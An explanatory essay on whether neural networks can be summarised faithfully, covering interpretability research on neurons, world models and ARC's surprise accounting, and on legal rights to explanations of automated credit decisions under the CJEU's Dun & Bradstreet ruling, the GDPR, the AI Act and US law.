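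A paper published in October 2025 on *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's website for research on the insides of models, reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. A model could have some access to its states and still describe its arithmetic wrongly, much as people can report pain without knowing how their nerves work.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

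A network can also make excellent predictions about something without learning the short law that governs it. Similarly, Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to problems unrelated to orbits.

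Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets and tested whether it had learned only to predict orbits, as Kepler could, or also Newton's law of gravitation, which explains them. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The team then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples to do this well.

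The transformer predicted forces poorly. A program that searched for a formula to fit these predictions found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for different tasks.

A similar test used the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that represents the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns something new about them. It should also usually distinguish sequences that lead to different positions. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which had been enough for predicting moves.

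These tests show how a network generalises after further training, but only indirectly what it computed before. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results also depend on how the network was built. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud in the network's internal map, and the network could not measure distance well enough to calculate a force that depends on it.

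Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it, as Kepler would have done. With only the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces internally.

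Both versions predict orbits, but each follows a different compact rule. The designers knew that Newton's equation needs only the last two positions if the time between them is short, but a lender that wants its network to learn a simple law of default doesn't know what that law would look like, or whether there is one.

### How readable single neurons are

The work on arithmetic relied on describing a neuron's behaviour in words, which for years most researchers thought was rarely possible. The best-known example of a neuron that was hard to describe came from an image-recognition network, and it responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore began to train a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that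 model instead of the original network.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped find some of the original evidence, argued that the field had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives another example, a language-model neuron that responds to a mixture of text that looks arbitrary unless you know how it developed. The neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

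Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, using weaker tools on an older model. Cammarata calls the new figure a rough pointer because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

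In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in a newer Qwen model. Each description is a surrogate for one neuron. In a forward simulation test, another model, given only the description, could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. This task is fairly easy. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted word by word from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

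*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron raises the score of the name "John" both after a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and after an unrelated one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The paper found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

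*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in January that describing a computation takes no more neurons than it would take features from a separately trained model. Together, these studies make a strong case that many neurons do something a person can state in a sentence. Chris Potts of Stanford University is not persuaded by the wider conclusion, and told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before.

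### Simple parts and a complicated whole

A network might not have a short description even if one sentence perfectly described each of its neurons. Tigges and colleagues report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raises the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but the remaining 7.8% still amounts to 320 neurons in each layer for every piece of text. At one sentence per neuron, describing how a network with 40 such layers processes a single word would take 12,800 sentences.

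Larger models seem to need more neurons for each piece of text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it still needed about twenty times as many for each piece of text.

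Reading a description of every neuron would still not be enough, because neurons in later layers respond to combinations of earlier ones. Suppose one neuron in the lender's network raises the risk estimate when an account runs out of money in the last week of the month. A later neuron cancels that effect if a salary arrives on the first, and a third reverses the cancellation if the salary has recently fallen. Each description is simple and true, but none is enough to predict the decision for an applicant who fits all three. Even counting only pairs, the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for subtraction form more than five million combinations.

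Redundancy is another difficulty. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A lender could switch off one readable neuron that pushed towards refusal and still get the same refusal from the others.

### Can a summary at a higher level be true?

Someone could reply that a short statement about a network might be true even if it mentions none of the network's individual computations, just as "The gas pushed the piston out because it was heated" is true although it mentions no molecules.

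A short rule sometimes seems to describe part of a network's computation correctly. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers Austin. Anthropic's researchers found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The rule "the model first identifies the state and then recalls its capital" leaves out nearly everything that the neurons do, but it includes this intermediate step and correctly predicts the effect of changing it.

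The same test counts against the explanation "it carried the one", because the researchers found no carried digit to change. "It multiplies the two numbers" avoids that problem because it describes only outputs, not intermediate steps, but it is wrong for about a quarter of Llama3-8B's multiplications in digits. "It has learned gravity" implied that Vafa's transformer would soon produce correct forces, but the transformer didn't.

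A higher-level summary can therefore be mechanistically faithful about the steps it mentions, but to show that it is, researchers have to change those steps inside the network and observe the effect. A summary may still be unfaithful even if it is short and the neurons it summarizes are readable.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems safe, wants mathematical explanations that a computer can use to estimate how a network will behave. It does not require that people be able to read them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out the idea.

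The obvious mathematical approach is to prove that a network behaves well. ARC-supported researchers did this for a small transformer by proving a lower bound on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the tightest bound but makes the proof very long, while proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure are shorter for the same bound, which suggests that a proof's length and tightness together measure how well someone understands the network.

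ARC doubts that this kind of proof can work for large networks. A proof must cover every way the parts could interact, including by accident, and allow for the worst case of each. These worst cases add up until the guarantee is of little use. It is also very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

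A *heuristic explanation* gives a best guess, assuming there is no pattern until someone points one out. For π, the guess is one tenth. Here "heuristic" describes a kind of argument, not a part of the network. The argument's conclusion, unlike a proof's, may change when someone finds more structure. ARC produced such an explanation for the same small transformer, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

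Surprise accounting measures how good a heuristic explanation is by its total surprise, with a lower total meaning a better explanation. The total has two parts. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to work out for no apparent reason. The second is the surprise that remains after accepting the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin flip.

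ARC's example is a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a last gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the output is TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
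| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, 256 TRUE outputs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so each output then carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. For all 256 outputs, that is about 106.25 bits.

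The two halves have 15 pairs of matching places where a NOT gate could be. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one place has a NOT, and in each of the other seven, either both do or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of a TRUE output from 75% to 78.125%. That saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 added.

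The third pattern, in seven pairs of gates, takes seven bits to describe and explains everything that is left. It makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half, in the way that "not-A or not-B" is the opposite of "A and B". One of the two halves is always true, so the last OR gate always gives TRUE. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it to get the bottom half, so there is no reason to expect an explanation that takes fewer bits in total.

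This method specifies exactly when a long list counts as an explanation, which readability leaves vague. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, such as people's birth dates, and no other account has a lower total surprise, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation.

The 23-bit explanation is both readable and a proof, but ARC does not expect an explanation of a large network to be either. ARC plans to start from a general form of explanation with many adjustable numbers and have a computer set them to minimise total surprise, preferably while the network is being trained. The result might be as unreadable as the network, but it could still help to estimate how often the network would do something dangerous, or to flag an output produced in an unusual way.

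When ARC published the example, it was still designing algorithms to find such explanations. In October 2026, researchers were still far from explaining large networks. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC, commenting on Cammarata's essay that month, estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

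## What the law accepts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, identified in court papers as CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what companies must tell people about automated decisions.

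CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court had held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the company acting on it draws strongly on the score, even if a different company produced it.

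The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company objected that its method was a trade secret, but it lost in court in 2019. The company had already told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It added nothing after losing, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, accepted the earlier explanation as enough.

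When CK challenged the city, a court in Vienna found clear signs that the company's account was false. The score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what a company has to disclose, and whether the person must be able to check it.

### A short account of the real procedure

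The Court held that an explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just send someone a complex formula or list every step of the calculation. The explanation must also describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. A company must provide this explanation even when its system is complex.

According to the Court, the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. Both demands serve this purpose, since someone who receives a false explanation will probably contest the wrong thing. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference and how it had reached the result that led to the refusal.

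An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK much more, including the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year. She could then have checked the company's account herself. The Court did not require this disclosure. People can check that the data about them are correct, but when a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

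A lender therefore has to expect that someone outside the company may compare its explanation with its model, which is possible only if the relevant records exist. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warn that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version or cut-offs that shaped a particular result.

### Which loan explanations would pass

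Suppose applicant 7, who had missed two payments and was using 80% of the credit limit, asks the hypothetical lender for an explanation. The Court did not discuss surrogates or neural networks, so the table applies the judgment's two requirements to cases the Court did not decide.

| What the lender sends | What made the decision | Concise and intelligible? | Describes what the lender actually applied? |
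|---|---|---|---|
| "We decline anyone with two or more missed payments, and you had two." | that rule | yes | yes |
| The same sentence | the network, which uses only account balances | yes | no |
| The network's 14,100 weights | the network | no | yes, in full |
| "You would have got the loan if you had been using 60% of your limit." | the network, which the lender reran on altered data | yes | partly |
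| A reason generated by a language model | the language model | yes | unknown |

The first two explanations have identical wording, and the rule's 90% fidelity does not make the second acceptable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that challenging an explanation from LIME or SHAP, a similar method, means challenging an approximation built by a different system.

A lender that uses a points score to make decisions can meet both demands by showing applicants how their points add up. In addition to Rudin's argument, this gives lenders a legal reason to decide with a short rule.

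A lender can meet the second demand even if its model is too complex for a description that is both short and exact, because the Court asked for procedure and principles, not a way to recalculate the result. For example, "Our model looks only at your account balances, and yours were high for most of the year" omits nearly all of the network's arithmetic but names the right facts. To know that this statement is true, the lender has to test the network, not just fit a rule to its decisions. The Court did not specify how much such a summary may omit.

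### Saying what would have changed the result

The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find an explanation clear enough if it told CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The lender should find the counterfactual by running the model itself, because a surrogate can get it wrong, as applicant 7's second rejection showed.

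Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She gets a pay rise, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. But the bank's statement applied only to a 32-year-old earning $50,000 with exactly $14,000 in the bank. A complex model may refuse her now that she is older, or refuse someone who has saved more than $14,000.

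Günther and colleagues propose that lenders add a card stating when the advice holds. In their example, from German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, a larger amount also works as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant may change the decision. To write such a card, a lender must work out how its model's decision changes as the applicant's details change, which takes much more work than finding a single counterfactual.

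### Other rights to an explanation

The EU's revised consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask for a person to intervene and review the decision. These rights cover more cases than the GDPR right because they apply even when a person makes the final decision.

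Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. It applies when the decision is based on certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act has probably applied since its original date of 2 August 2026, but a July amendment leaves room for dispute. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules in the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems this right covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. But those sections include the rules for classifying a system as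 high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has nothing to apply to yet.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive applies instead. Günther and colleagues, by contrast, use a loan applicant as their example of someone who may have rights under Article 86.

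Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you did not reach a qualifying score" is not specific enough. The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, which closely resembles the European Court's second demand. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

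The American duty is easier to meet in one respect, because a lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The Act itself requires specific reasons, so that duty is still in force and does not depend on regulators' changing guidance about AI.

### Explanation or justification

Several critics doubt that these rights help the people who use them. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that research meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts reviewed typical machine-generated explanations with the GDPR in mind, and the study found that these lacked information and were hard to understand, even for people with legal training.

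Górski calls technical explanations for consumers a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply with the law without telling people anything useful. Engineers designed most of these methods to help other engineers improve models. Some courts have also accepted very general explanations. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the average weight of each factor across all cases. But income might have half the weight on average while credit history decides a particular application. Such averages are probably not enough after the CK ruling, because the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the result in their own case.

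Górski wants lenders to give a justification instead, consisting of the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. We don't expect judges to explain their rulings by describing their brain activity. The distinction resembles Clancey's between a trace and a justification, and it shows what short rules can lack. "We decline anyone with two or more missed payments" leaves out why missed payments matter, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule omitted the drug's effect on teeth.

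But someone can write a good justification for a decision that had quite different causes. Górski accepts this in the case of judges, whose published reasons may leave out their intuitions and biases. A lender that did the same would seem to fail the Court's second demand. Górski also suggests that a language model could draft the justifications, with logical rules to guard against false statements. Unless those rules check the draft against what the credit model did, the lender could produce a persuasive letter for any decision, which may discourage appeals that ought to succeed. It is safer to give a justification alongside a true account of which facts counted than in place of one.

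### Showing that a decision was wrong

An applicant who wants to overturn a loan refusal has to show that it was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that common explanation methods can't show this, even when the applicant's common sense about lending is correct. At most, these methods show that the model makes a mistake somewhere among similar cases.

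A counterfactual might show that the model declines an applicant using 76% of their credit limit but would approve the same person at 74%. If people this similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That suggests some of the model's risk estimates are wrong, but the refusal may still be right. An anchor can conflict with an applicant's belief that a high salary should be enough for a loan. If the applicant is right, the model is wrong about some people who fit both the anchor's rule and the applicant's, but not necessarily about this applicant.

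Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains its network 100 times from different random starting weights, and all the versions are about equally accurate. If 70 decline an applicant and 30 approve, then whichever decision the applicant's data warrant, at least 30 versions got it wrong. This shows that the lender's decision was risky but doesn't show that it was wrong, and applicants near the cut-off will often be able to point to similar disagreement. The lender also has to pay for training the extra models.

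The second is incorrect data. An applicant needs to see the data the lender used and find out what the model would decide with the correct figures. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) makes a similar proposal. One such test would have shown that the reason given to applicant 7 was false. Applicants can run these tests on paper if the model is a points score.

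The third is evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. On average, an ideal decision maker does at least as well with more information. But the lender's model has no input for the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three, partly because it lets them express their point of view and contest the decision. That is a broad reading, and the CK judgment does not go that far. The third kind matters even when a short rule makes the decision. In the opening example, the lender would refuse Applicant 8 under the rule, but this applicant repaid the loan. The lender's explanation would have been short and true, and the data correct, so only a fact outside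 the rule could have shown that the applicant was a good risk.
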